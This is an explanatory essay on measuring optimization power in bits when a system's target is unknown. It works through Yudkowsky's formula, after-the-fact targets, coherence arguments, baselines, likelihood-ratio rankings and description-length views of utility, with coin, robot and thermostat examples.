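# Measuring optimization power when the target is unknown

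## How is optimization measured in bits, and where does the target enter?

AI safety researchers usually use "optimization" to mean steering a system into a small part of the range of states it could have ended up in. Optimization power measures how small that part is, in bits. The concept is deliberately broad, covering a chess program working toward a win, natural selection, an engineer designing a car and, on some accounts, a ball rolling into a valley. Applying it does not require looking inside the system, because it depends on where the system ends up and how unlikely an outcome at least that good was by default.

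The measure works only once someone has ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst. With an unfamiliar system, that ranking is often what an observer wants to learn.

The measure goes back to two blog posts by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The earlier one, *Optimization* (2008), uses a Toyota Corolla as an example. The car contains about 10<sup>29</sup> atoms, and almost none of their possible arrangements would be a vehicle. Even rearranging only the parts of the air conditioner would produce thousands of different cars, nearly all of them worse. The Corolla is not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible, but it is still heavily optimized because its designers had to hit a tiny target in a huge space of designs.

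### Outcomes, rankings and baselines

The *outcome space* is the set of states a system could have ended in. For three coin flips it has eight members, from HHH to TTT.

A *preference ordering* ranks all the outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the two standard conditions on such a ranking. Completeness means that of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The mathematics does not require a mind that does the preferring, as the researcher Alex Altair stresses in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). In one of Altair's examples, space probes land on a foggy planet and roll to the bottom of a crater. The ordering is "lower is better", which is not written down anywhere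 in the probes or the crater.

A *target* is whatever a process is said to optimize for. It can be a full ordering of outcomes or just a set of them, which amounts to an ordering with two ranks, inside the set and outside it. In Altair's second example, a rocket that carries samples home from the same planet, the target is the set of outcomes in which the samples are safely back on Earth.

The *baseline distribution* gives the probabilities of the outcomes if no optimization were taking place. In the simplest case all outcomes are equally likely, and adding up probabilities reduces to counting. (How to choose a baseline in less simple cases is a matter of dispute.)

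### The formula

Take an outcome *x*. Add up the baseline probabilities *p(y)* of every outcome *y* that ranks at least as high as *x*, including *x* itself. The optimization power of *x* is minus the base-2 logarithm of that sum:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succsim x} p(y)$$

Yudkowsky (2008) states this in words in *Measuring Optimization Power* and explains that a logarithm is practical because the probabilities get absurdly small. Nobody would get a play as good as Shakespeare's by randomly reordering the letters in a book a trillion times, or even vastly more. Each additional bit halves the probability, so 20 bits corresponds to a target with a probability of about one in a million.

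With eight equally likely outcomes and no ties, the scores come out as follows.

| Place in the ranking | Outcomes at least as good | Baseline probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2nd | 2 | 2/8 | 2 |
| 3rd | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 4th | 4 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 5th | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 6th | 6 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 7th | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8 | 8/8 | 0 |

Three fair coin flips, ranked by number of heads, again give eight equally likely outcomes, but this time some are tied. HHH is the only outcome with the highest rank, so it scores 3 bits. HHT ties with HTH and THH, and HHH ranks above them, so four of the eight outcomes are at least as good as HHT and it scores 1 bit. An outcome with one head scores about 0.19 bits, and TTT scores 0 bits.

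The coins also show how optimization power differs from self-information in ordinary information theory. The self-information, or "surprise", of an event with probability *p* is the logarithm of 1/*p* (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*). HHH and HHT each have a surprise of 3 bits, since each sequence comes up one time in eight. Optimization power is the surprise of a larger event, "something at least this good happened", and the ranking determines which outcomes belong to that event.

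Altair calls the quantity *absolute optimization*, and is a little uneasy about its zero point. Only the worst outcome scores zero, so luck alone can produce a positive score. In the table above, a random outcome scores 1.09 bits on average. Altair therefore expects differences between scores to be more useful than the scores themselves. *Relative optimization* is the score of a later state minus the score of an earlier one. Going from one head to two is worth 1 − 0.19 = 0.81 bits, and going back is worth −0.81 bits.

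The terminology is not settled. *Optimization*, a wiki page from Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, whereas Yudkowsky's measure does not take time into account.

### The two inputs

Yudkowsky says you can calculate the measure, at least in theory, if you have (A) the preference ordering of the agent or process and (B) a measure of the space of outcomes. Both are inputs to the calculation. If the coins and the baseline stay the same but the ranking is reversed so that tails are better, HHH drops from 3 bits to zero and TTT rises to 3. If HHT alone is ranked at the top, it scores 3 bits instead of 1, and any other outcome would also score 3 bits if it alone were ranked at the top.

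His thermodynamic example shows the same dependence in physics. A switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and you do not know which way it is set. You force it to "saved". That removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, and the second law of thermodynamics requires you to dump at least one bit of entropy somewhere else, for instance by radiating a photon of waste heat. Total physical entropy has not gone down. But the ordering ranks saved worlds above destroyed ones and treats all the photon's possible states as equal, so by that ordering the world has improved by one bit. The result would be different under an ordering that ranked photon states and ignored the switch.

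Altair also explicitly treats the criterion as an "input parameter" to the definition. Altair's reason is that for any criterion, one can imagine a process that improves the world by that criterion, and a definition should not rule some of them out in advance. Altair adds that in virtually all practical cases, there is some criterion that a system is more or less objectively optimizing for. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the world, and the formula provides no evidence for it.

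*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same structure. It defines an optimizer as a function that takes an amount of optimizing power *k*, a target value function *g* that assigns a number to each state, and an initial probability distribution *p*, and returns a new distribution over states. At zero power, the distribution doesn't change. As *k* rises, the expected value of *g* never falls, and in the limit all the probability gathers on the states where *g* is highest. The paper's standard example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the initial probability of each state by *e<sup>kg(x)</sup>* and then rescales the results to sum to one. Applied to the three coins, with *g* as the number of heads and *k* = 1, it raises the probability of HHH from 0.125 to 0.39.

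Cross and colleagues' *k* is an adjustable parameter rather than a count of bits, so their formalism is not interchangeable with Yudkowsky's. They also calculate a distribution of outcomes from a target and a power, while Yudkowsky calculates a power from a target and an outcome. Neither definition gives a way to infer a target from outcomes.

### Uncertain results and utility functions

So far the outcome has been a settled fact. Actions usually have uncertain results, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) handles this by averaging. If an action *a* leads to outcome *x* with probability *p<sub>a</sub>(x)*, its optimization power is the expected number of bits:

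$$\mathrm{OP}(a) = \sum_x p_a(x)\,\mathrm{OP}(x)$$

Suppose someone places one of the three coins heads up and flips the other two. The probability of three heads is now 1/4, of two heads 1/2, and of one head 1/4, so the action averages 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.05 = 1.30 bits. Flipping all three coins fairly averages 0.82 bits, which is also above zero.

Averaging raises a problem that does not arise with a single known outcome, because choices between gambles depend on *how much* better one outcome is than another, and an ordering doesn't contain that information. In a discussion of the same essay, Altair gave an example with five states, ranked A < B < C < D < E. The ordering doesn't determine whether a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D is better than a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the states have values of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected value of 2.4. Without changing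 the ranking, raising E's value to 5 makes the second gamble better, at 3.0, and lowering it to 3.5 makes the second gamble worse, at 2.1.

A *utility function* supplies the missing numbers. It scores outcomes so that the expected score also settles choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to find the scores for a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We adjust the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller finds it exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok scores 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. A scale with Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 represents the same preferences, because adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number changes no choice.

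Taking expected bits therefore implicitly treats bits as utilities, even though the gaps between them come from the baseline rather than from anyone's preferences. If A to E are equally likely by default, the first of Altair's gambles has 1.02 expected bits and the second has 1.39, even if the agent barely prefers E to D. For uncertain outcomes, Yudkowsky instead started with a utility function and measured the share of all possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as the chosen plan's. This accounts for how much better one outcome is than another, but it requires a utility function rather than just an ordering.

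Using only the ordering of outcomes avoids a problem that arises when utilities are built into the original formula. The utility version measures what share of the baseline expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring utility upward from the worst outcome. But then adding an imaginary outcome with zero probability and a hugely negative utility changes the scores, when it should make no difference.

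### Policies, goals and description lengths

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for each history of observations. For example, a thermostat's policy might be "Turn on the heating whenever the last reading was below 19 degrees." A policy contains more than a record of what happened because it also covers what the agent would have done if it had observed something else. Two different policies can lead to the same outcome, and the formula above would give them the same score.

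People pursue some things for their own sake (*terminal goals*) and others because they lead to something else (*instrumental goals*). Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the difference with a trip to buy chocolate. You put your car keys in your pocket so you can drive to the supermarket. When you hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, you take the keys out again, because you only wanted them in your pocket as a means of getting chocolate.

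The same essay makes the difference exact with a minimal decision system, which consists of a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. In its example, a sister has pneumonia, and her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She has a 90% chance of surviving with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, so the system administers penicillin. The utility function includes the terminal goal, her survival, but not penicillin, which is valuable only because it makes her survival more likely. Someone with the same utility function who believed that penicillin causes pneumonia would withhold it. An observer who sees only the action sees the combined effect of utilities and beliefs.

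The *description length* of an object, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of ten thousand 1s has a very short description because a one-line loop prints it. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) show in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that fewer than one in 2<sup>*k*</sup> strings of a given length can be compressed by more than *k* bits. Switching to another programming language changes the description length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. This constant hardly matters for long strings but can dominate the figure for short ones, and Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a bare statement such as "this string has complexity *b*" does not mean much. No program can compute description length in general, but ordinary compression software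 gives usable upper estimates.

Orderings have description lengths too. "More heads is better" takes a few words to state for any number of coins. An arbitrary ranking of the eight results of three flips is one of 40,320 possible rankings without ties, so specifying it takes a little over 15 bits.

### Whether, how much, and toward what

Three questions about a system are easy to run together: whether it has optimized anything, how much, and toward what.

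Altair distinguishes how much optimization occurred from what optimization is by comparing it to length. Objects have length, but that isn't what "object" means. Similarly, the number of bits measures how much optimization occurred, while optimization itself is the movement of a system's state up an ordering. A high score is also not always good evidence that an optimizer was at work. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post supposed we knew in advance that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces an outcome that good less than once in a thousand tries. To judge whether optimization occurred, you need to know what an optimizer would probably have done, as well as what would have happened without one.

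Optimization can't be measured in bits until outcomes have been ordered by preference, because moving up one ordering means moving down its reverse. Yudkowsky illustrates this with 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string, and asks how you know that no mind wanted exactly that string. If one did, the result counts as 30 bits of optimization, because it hit a target of about one in a billion. If the mind only wanted as many heads as possible, the same string probably counts as a bit or so.

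## Why does every outcome score highly for some target?

In the example of the 30 coin flips, we could imagine a mind that wanted exactly the string that came up, whichever string it was. We could do the same for any outcome of any system.

### The proof

Take an outcome *x* with baseline probability *p(x)*. Since *x* ranks at least as high as itself, the sum in the formula for optimization power always includes *p(x)*, and the score can't exceed −log<sub>2</sub> *p(x)*. Now pick an ordering with *x* alone at the top. The sum shrinks to the single term *p(x)*, and the score reaches its ceiling:

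$$\max_{\succsim}\ \mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the ordering. It is the self-information of *x*, which can be calculated from the baseline alone. If there are *N* equally likely outcomes, the maximum is log<sub>2</sub> *N* for every one of them, so searching for the highest-scoring ordering gives the same number whatever happened. With unequal probabilities, the maximum varies. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it is 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails, but only because tails are rarer, which was already in the baseline.

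An *after-the-fact target* is one that somebody builds from the observed outcome so that the outcome scores as highly as possible. Treating that score as evidence is called the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a bullseye around the hole.

The problem is worse for continuous outcomes. Altair points out in *Draft: Detecting optimization* that any single state of a continuous system has a baseline probability of zero, so a target chosen after the fact scores infinitely many bits. This is due more to the choice of ordering than to continuity itself. In the comments on the introductory draft, Altair considers a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 and in effect ranks smaller numbers higher. A result of 0.25 then scores 2 bits, and only a result of exactly 0 scores infinity. Real instruments have limited precision, so the after-the-fact score would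 be finite, but it would depend on the instrument. Reading the number to ten binary digits gives 10 bits, and each further digit adds another bit, even though the system has done nothing more.

### Eight states, 40,320 rankings

Eight equally likely states can be ranked without ties in 40,320 ways. The observed state takes each place in 5,040 of these rankings, because the other seven states can be arranged in 7! = 5,040 ways. It gets 3 bits from the rankings that put it first, 2 bits from those that put it second, and so on down to zero from those that put it last. A ranking drawn at random gives it 1.09 bits on average, the same as a random state gets from a fixed ranking.

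The gap between 3 and 1.09 bits widens as the number of equally likely outcomes grows, because the maximum score keeps rising while the average over random rankings approaches log<sub>2</sub> *e*, or about 1.44 bits. For 30 coin flips, the outcome scores 30 bits against a target chosen after the fact, but still averages only about 1.44 against a random ranking. A high score against an after-the-fact target therefore mostly reflects the size of the outcome space.

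Suppose an observer somehow knew that the maximal score was genuine, and that the system really did rank the observed state first. This would still leave 5,040 rankings. Singling out one ranking from 40,320 takes 15.3 bits, and singling out one from 5,040 takes 12.3, so the observer has learned 3 bits and has 12.3 to go. (Allowing ties doesn't help. There are then 545,835 possible rankings, and 47,293 of them have the observed state alone at the top.)

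### Who noticed

The problem came up as soon as Yudkowsky proposed the measure. In September 2008, the economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that we can always find preferences that explain a given behaviour, unless we start with fairly narrow expectations about which preferences are possible. He found it interesting that this seems to cause little trouble in practice.

Yudkowsky had already asked in his post how anyone knows a mind's preference ordering. He proposed using some of the evidence to infer the ordering, using the ordering to infer the mind's power, and then using both to predict new outcomes. Six weeks later he returned to the question with the 30 coin flips, and this time his answer relied on description length. He argued that a claim about what a mind wants should shorten the description of what happens.

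A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised the same difficulty about Yudkowsky's example of a switch that saves the world. Yudkowsky had once said that for every mind that thinks a moral argument supports some terminal value, an equal and opposite mind thinks it supports the reverse. The commenter asked whether this also holds for optimization. Flipping the switch saves the world and also radiates a photon of waste heat, and the commenter wondered whether another mind could see only the photon and think "photon maximiser accidentally hits switch".

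The photon's state could also be treated as the target, and that interpretation might even get the higher score. Suppose the photon could have left in any of 1,024 equally likely states. An ordering based only on the switch gives the event 1 bit. An ordering that ignores the switch and ranks the photon's actual state highest gives it 10 bits. Most people would find the switch interpretation far more sensible, but they can't have based that judgment on the number of bits.

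Altair posed the problem as a paradox in 2023, asking whether someone could claim that any system strongly optimizes for whatever state it ends in, if any ordering of states is allowed. Altair calls this an extremely good question that needs an answer before we accept the framework. The problem also came up when a reader of the introductory draft suspected that a solar flare would count as an optimizer. Altair was willing to accept that, since this concept of optimization is meant to be weaker than agency, but added that the framework has a more general problem with orderings copied from the path a system took. Altair considers this general problem important but solved, again using description length.

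### Any policy maximizes some utility function

Someone might hope that the trouble comes from seeing too little, and that it would go away if we knew what an agent would do in every possible situation. It doesn't. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, supposes that we know an agent's entire policy and asks whether we could then tell if the agent maximizes expected utility. The question turns out to be empty, because every policy does. For a history *h* and an action *a*, define

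$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, and one that departs from it collects less. The policy is therefore optimal for *U*.

Over 100 readings, the thermostat that heats below 19 degrees scores 100 out of 100 on its own *U*. A thermostat wired backwards, which heats only when the room is warm, also scores 100 out of 100, but on a different *U*. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. Both Shah and AI Impacts note that others had made this observation before.

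This seems to conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that an agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function if its preferences between gambles meet a few conditions. If every policy maximizes some utility function, the conditions seem unnecessary. Shah explains that most of them concern gambles, and there are no gambles to observe when a known policy leads to a single, certain history. The only condition left is transitivity, which is easy to satisfy by ranking the history that the agent chose above the others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any record of behaviour, even one that doesn't reveal the whole policy, is consistent with a coherent agent, because the agent might have a utility function that ranks that record highest.

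Shah was arguing against the inference that a very intelligent AI will look to us like an expected utility maximizer and must therefore be pursuing goals in a dangerous way. If a twitching creature also counts as an expected utility maximizer, then the step from looking like one to pursuing goals dangerously needs other support.

The construction depends on letting utility be assigned to whole histories, including the agent's own actions. Some behavior can't be explained as climbing a ranking of states. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky considers a population in which gene variant A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A population that keeps cycling through the three can't be climbing any ranking of them, because it returns to where it started. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the cycling as optimization unless the states along the way are valuable in themselves. Altair's method of copying an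 ordering from a system's path likewise makes every step an improvement only if the system never returns to an earlier state. Rankings of histories don't have this limit, because they can put "going round the loop" at the top. Formal measures of goal-directedness have to exclude Shah's *U* in some way to be useful.

### Targets chosen before the outcome

The proof assumed that the observer could choose the ordering after seeing *x*. If the observer must choose it beforehand, a high score is evidence of optimization, so the original measure is still useful.

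If the ordering is chosen in advance, the chance of scoring *k* bits or more under the baseline is at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. The outcomes that score at least *k* bits are at the top of the ranking, and the sum for the lowest-ranked of them includes the probabilities of them all. That sum is at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup> because the outcome scores at least *k* bits. With a target chosen afterwards to fit the outcome, the chance of getting the maximal score is 1.

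Suppose someone writes a random-looking string of 30 heads and tails, seals it in an envelope, and then flips a coin 30 times. A match between the flips and the string would be very surprising, but it would mean nothing if the person had copied the string from the flips afterward. The optimization power is 30 bits in both cases. The match is surprising only if the outcome didn't influence the choice of target. A string found in a drawer a week later is therefore as good as the sealed one, whether or not it was written before the flips, as long as we can rule out that anyone copied it from the results.

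The rules of a game set the target before play begins. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Its opponent can't predict its exact moves or the final position, but can predict that the final position will be one that the rules of chess count as a win for Deep Blue.

There are intermediate cases. If an observer draws up a list of *m* targets in advance and reports only the best score, the chance that it reaches *k* bits is at most *m* × 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. Having *m* candidates therefore costs up to log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits. With eight equally likely states and eight candidates, each with a different state alone at the top, the best score is always 3 bits and the cost is also 3 bits, which leaves nothing. (Charging each target for its description length extends this accounting to an unlimited supply of targets.)

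An observer with no candidate target can take one from the first outcome and test it on later ones. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a machine that solves a simplified Rubik's cube with eight states and always leaves it in the same one. Each run scores 3 bits, and scores from independent runs add up, so two runs score 6 bits. If the observer learned the target from the first run, only the second run's 3 bits count as a test, because a randomly scrambled cube would match the target one time in eight. With ten runs, the last nine provide 27 bits.

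Even with repeated runs, an observer can still choose the target after seeing the results. Two runs have 64 possible pairs of results, and whichever pair occurs scores 6 bits on a ranking that puts that pair first. The test works only if the observer assumes that the ordering stays the same from run to run. Yudkowsky relied on this assumption in his reply to Hanson. He argued that most of the things we usefully describe as optimizers have preferences that last longer than the time between our observations, and that suspecting this is enough to deal with aliens or with evolution. Things of the same kind, such as humans, also tend to want similar things. This seems right to me for the usual cases, but it is information about the world that the observer brings to the measurement.

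### When several targets pass

Passing a fair test shows that the baseline alone describes the system poorly, and that the target helps predict where the system ends up. Other targets may pass too, so a pass doesn't show that the target is the right one.

Comparing the scores of candidate targets won't identify the right one. For example, a process might make three coins match, producing HHH half the time and TTT the other half. Five candidate targets, all chosen in advance, score as follows.

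| Candidate target | Bits for HHH | Bits for TTT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coin heads | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| As many heads as possible | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| HHH, all else tied | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| All three coins the same | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| HHH first, TTT second, all else tied | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The correct target, "all three coins the same", comes second. The top-scoring target also favours heads, which the process doesn't. Breaking a tie in any ranking never lowers an outcome's score, because it can only remove outcomes from the set that ranks at least as high. Choosing targets by their bits therefore favours rankings that are too fine, even on fresh data.

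To tell these two targets apart, the observer has to compare the outcomes expected under each. A process that preferred HHH and could control the coins should produce it more than half the time. A preference ordering doesn't imply any such frequency without an estimate of the process's power, so Yudkowsky wants to infer both the ordering and the power. He told Hanson that beliefs about a system's preferences should let us predict outcomes in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others.

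Sometimes rival rankings make the same predictions. After a million runs of the cube-solving machine, all 5,040 rankings that put the state it always reaches at the top still fit. We could start to learn the order of the other seven states only if something prevented the machine from reaching the first.

A target can also pass because it is a means to something else. *Optimization* describes finding alien machinery in space whose cables turn out to be flexible, high-temperature superconductors. A human engineer already knows what makes a cable good at carrying current, so the target doesn't come from the alien cable. The cable scores extremely well on that target, which is strong evidence of optimization even though the engineer may have no idea what the electricity was for.

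Some targets pass every test, yet nobody wants to call them goals. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether the principle of least action is "infinitely intelligent" by Yudkowsky's definition. The principle uses a quantity called the action to pick out the path that a group of moving bodies will take, and the real path always has less action than the best path the commenter could think of. (Strictly, the action only has to be stationary, which doesn't always mean smallest.) Physicists settled on this target long ago, and it keeps correctly predicting new observations. That makes it a very good regularity, but few people would conclude that planets want to minimize their action.

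### Measuring with a goal in mind

Altair thinks the circularity isn't a problem in practice, because we always have a goal in mind when we want to measure optimization. We may want to know how best to get something, or we may worry that another optimization process poses specific dangers to our goals. Nobody worries about a process that optimizes for a random ordering of states.

For many purposes, it is enough to measure a system against your own ordering of outcomes. Engineers who build a rocket to bring samples home know what they want from it, and can measure how well it does without asking what the rocket is "really" optimizing for. You can also use your own ordering to judge whether a threatening system is making the world worse by your standards.

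An ordering taken from your own concerns is less helpful when you want to predict what an unfamiliar system will do. It measures how the system's results affect those concerns, but the system may be aiming at something you haven't thought of. Someone who ranked outcomes by whether the world survives would credit the photon maximiser with one bit for hitting the switch, and might well trust it with the next switch, where the best setting for the photon could be "destroyed".

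## Can the baseline distribution single out the target?

An observer who doesn't know what a system is aiming at may still know a lot about what would happen without it. That knowledge goes into the baseline distribution, the other input to the measure. The observer might be able to calculate the target from the baseline, or from the baseline and the system's behaviour together, without supplying a ranking.

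### Kinds of baseline

The simplest baseline gives every outcome equal weight. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair suggests this for an observer who knows nothing about the system. An observer who knows something should use the most spread-out distribution consistent with that knowledge. But equal weights depend on how someone lists the outcomes. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list with one entry for the laws of physics holding and a huge number for different ways of breaking them. If the first entry also ranks highest, every ordinary event scores an enormous number of bits.

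For a machine, a more natural baseline is what would happen if it weren't there. Another comment on the same essay gives the example of a room-tidying robot. Its builder puts the chance of a tidy room without the robot at 1 in 2,048. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) shows how to calculate such a baseline. You choose a reference agent, for example one that always takes a "null action", and pair it with the environment. This gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Given a distribution over starting states, you can calculate how likely each state is at each later time. A baseline with an idle agent differs slightly from one with no agent, since a robot standing idle in the middle of the floor makes a room less tidy. The reference agent could also act at random. If a robot that pushed things around blindly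 would leave the room tidy once in 64 tries, the working robot would score 6 bits for tidying it.

Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* defines *counterfactual optimization* as the number of bits a system gained from its actual starting state minus its average gain over a set of possible starting states. Suppose a crater has eight equally likely heights and every probe rolls to the bottom, which is worth 3 bits. A probe that starts at the rim gains all 3. A random starting position is already worth 1.09 bits on average, so the average gain is 1.91 bits, and the rim probe's counterfactual optimization is only 1.09 bits. Much of the crater's effect cancels out because probes that start elsewhere also roll to the bottom.

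The baseline can also be whatever a particular observer expects. Altair offers three possible baselines for the rocket that carries samples back to Earth. The observer could treat the samples as equally likely to end up anywhere in a region of space that contains both planets. Or the observer could consider only outcomes that release the energy in the fuel, or only orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch site. Altair concludes that there isn't always a clear, objective baseline, and that the choice depends on what you want to measure against.

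### What a baseline leaves open

The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the tidying robot's score:

| Baseline | Chance of a tidy room | Bits if tidy ranks higher | Bits if untidy ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Random actions | 1/64 | 6 | 0 |
| No robot | 1/2,048 | 11 | 0 |

Choosing a row determines how many bits each ranking gives, but not which ranking to use. Picking the column with the higher number would mean choosing the target after the fact.

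A baseline that gives every outcome equal weight doesn't distinguish one outcome from another. An unequal baseline lets you rank outcomes, with the rarest first. This ranking gives the right target for the tidying robot, but it gives the same target for a robot that makes a mess, because it doesn't depend on what the robot does. To find a system's target, an observer has to combine the baseline with the system's behaviour.

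### Ranking outcomes by how much likelier they became

The most promising approach is to rank outcomes by how much more likely the system makes them. The ranking uses the ratio *q(x)*/*p(x)*, highest first, where *q(x)* is the probability of outcome *x* with the system at work and *p(x)* is its baseline probability. An observer can estimate both probabilities by counting outcomes, without knowing what the system is for.

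A robot vacuum cleaner operates in a flat with four rooms, A to D, and its charger is in D. An observer checks at random times and finds it in D on 70% of checks and in each of the other rooms on 10%. The baseline could be a cleaner that wanders at random, or one that is switched off and stays at its charger unless someone moves it.

| Room | Actual | Random wandering | Ratio | Switched off | Ratio |
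|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Against random wandering, the ranking is D, C, B, A. We can also calculate how far the behaviour departs from the baseline overall, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

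This comes to 1.51 bits. It would be zero if the cleaner behaved exactly like the baseline, and the calculation doesn't assume any ordering.

When the baseline is the switched-off cleaner, the divergence is only 0.10 bits and D drops to last place, although the working cleaner's behaviour is the same. Both rankings are accurate, because the cleaner is in D more often than one that wanders randomly and less often than one that never leaves its charger. Neither ranking shows whether being in D is the goal.

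The ratio ordering gives the right answer in the earlier example of a process that makes three coins match, where choosing the target with the most bits gave the wrong one. HHH and TTT each go from 1/8 to 1/2, so they tie at the top with a ratio of 4, and everything else ties at zero. The ratios also don't depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. If you split room A into two equal halves, the actual and baseline probabilities both halve, so the ratio stays the same.

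For one kind of system, Cross and colleagues' Boltzmann optimizer, the ratios are enough to recover the target completely. The natural logarithm of each ratio is *kg(x)* plus a constant, where *k* is the optimizing power and *g(x)* is the value of the outcome. For three coins with *k* = 1 and *g* as the number of heads, the ratios are 3.13 for three heads, 1.15 for two, 0.42 for one and 0.16 for none, and each extra head adds exactly 1 to the logarithm. An observer who knew that the system works this way, and which baseline it started from, could work out both the order of the outcomes and how much better each one is.

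The method is useless with a single observation. The observed outcome has a frequency of 1 and all the others have 0, so the result is just the after-the-fact target. Even after many runs, every outcome that the system never reaches has a ratio of zero, whether the system avoids it or can't reach it. If a robot designed to make rooms spotless only ever gets them tidy, the ratios rank spotless rooms last.

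*Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, describes a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that uses the fact that divergence doesn't favour any goal. Garrabrant treats divergence as a measure of "disturbance", or how much an action changes the world. The amount of optimization is the least disturbance that could have achieved a result at least as good. Garrabrant calculates the divergence in the opposite direction, from the baseline to the new distribution, which gives 1.19 bits for the cleaner against random wandering. If the aim was to be in D, 1.15 bits of disturbance would have been enough, and the rest was unnecessary. If the aim was to be in A, the cleaner has done worse than the baseline, and its score is −0.33 bits. The disturbance is the same in both cases, and the scores differ because somebody supplied a different aim.

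### Side effects

Suppose the tidying robot has a motor that gives off heat. Without the robot, the room has a 1% chance of being tidy and, independently, a 1% chance of being warm. With the robot, these chances rise to 90% and 99%.

| Room | Baseline | With the robot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy and warm | 0.0001 | 0.891 | 8,910 |
| Untidy and warm | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 10 |
| Tidy and cool | 0.0099 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
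| Untidy and cool | 0.9801 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The builder wanted a tidy room and didn't care about the temperature. But the ratio ordering ranks an untidy warm room above a tidy cool one, because the robot heats the room more reliably than it tidies it. The logarithm of the ratio measures how strongly an outcome suggests that the robot has been there. A warm room and wheel marks on the carpet are both very good evidence of that.

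Leaving temperature out of the outcome space would solve the problem here, but the observer would already have to know that the heat was a side effect. If someone had built the same machine as a heater that moves objects away from its vents, the table would be identical, but the observer should leave out tidiness instead.

### Utility as description length

A goal can also be described as a probability distribution. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (John Wentworth, 2021) shows that this is always possible. The idea comes from data compression, where an efficient code uses short strings for likely outcomes and long strings for unlikely ones. If a model assigns outcome *x* a probability of *m(x)*, the best code for that model uses −log<sub>2</sub> *m(x)* bits for it. Suppose a model assigns high probability to there being a house on a building site. Under this model,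 a finished house has a short code and a pile of lumber has a long one, so building the house shortens the description of the site.

To turn any utility function *u* into such a model, make the probability of each outcome proportional to 2 to the power of its utility (Wentworth uses *e*, which makes no difference to the argument):

$$m(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\log_2 m(x) = -u(x) + \text{constant}$$

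The code for an outcome gets one bit shorter for every unit of utility. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore also minimizes the expected length of the world's description under *m*.

For utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the model's probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the code lengths are 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Moving from the worst outcome to the best shortens the code by 2 bits. Multiplying the utilities by ten changes no preferences, but the same move now shortens the code by 20 bits. The bits are only units of utility, which is why Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, don't think the equivalence is a useful way to measure optimization in bits.

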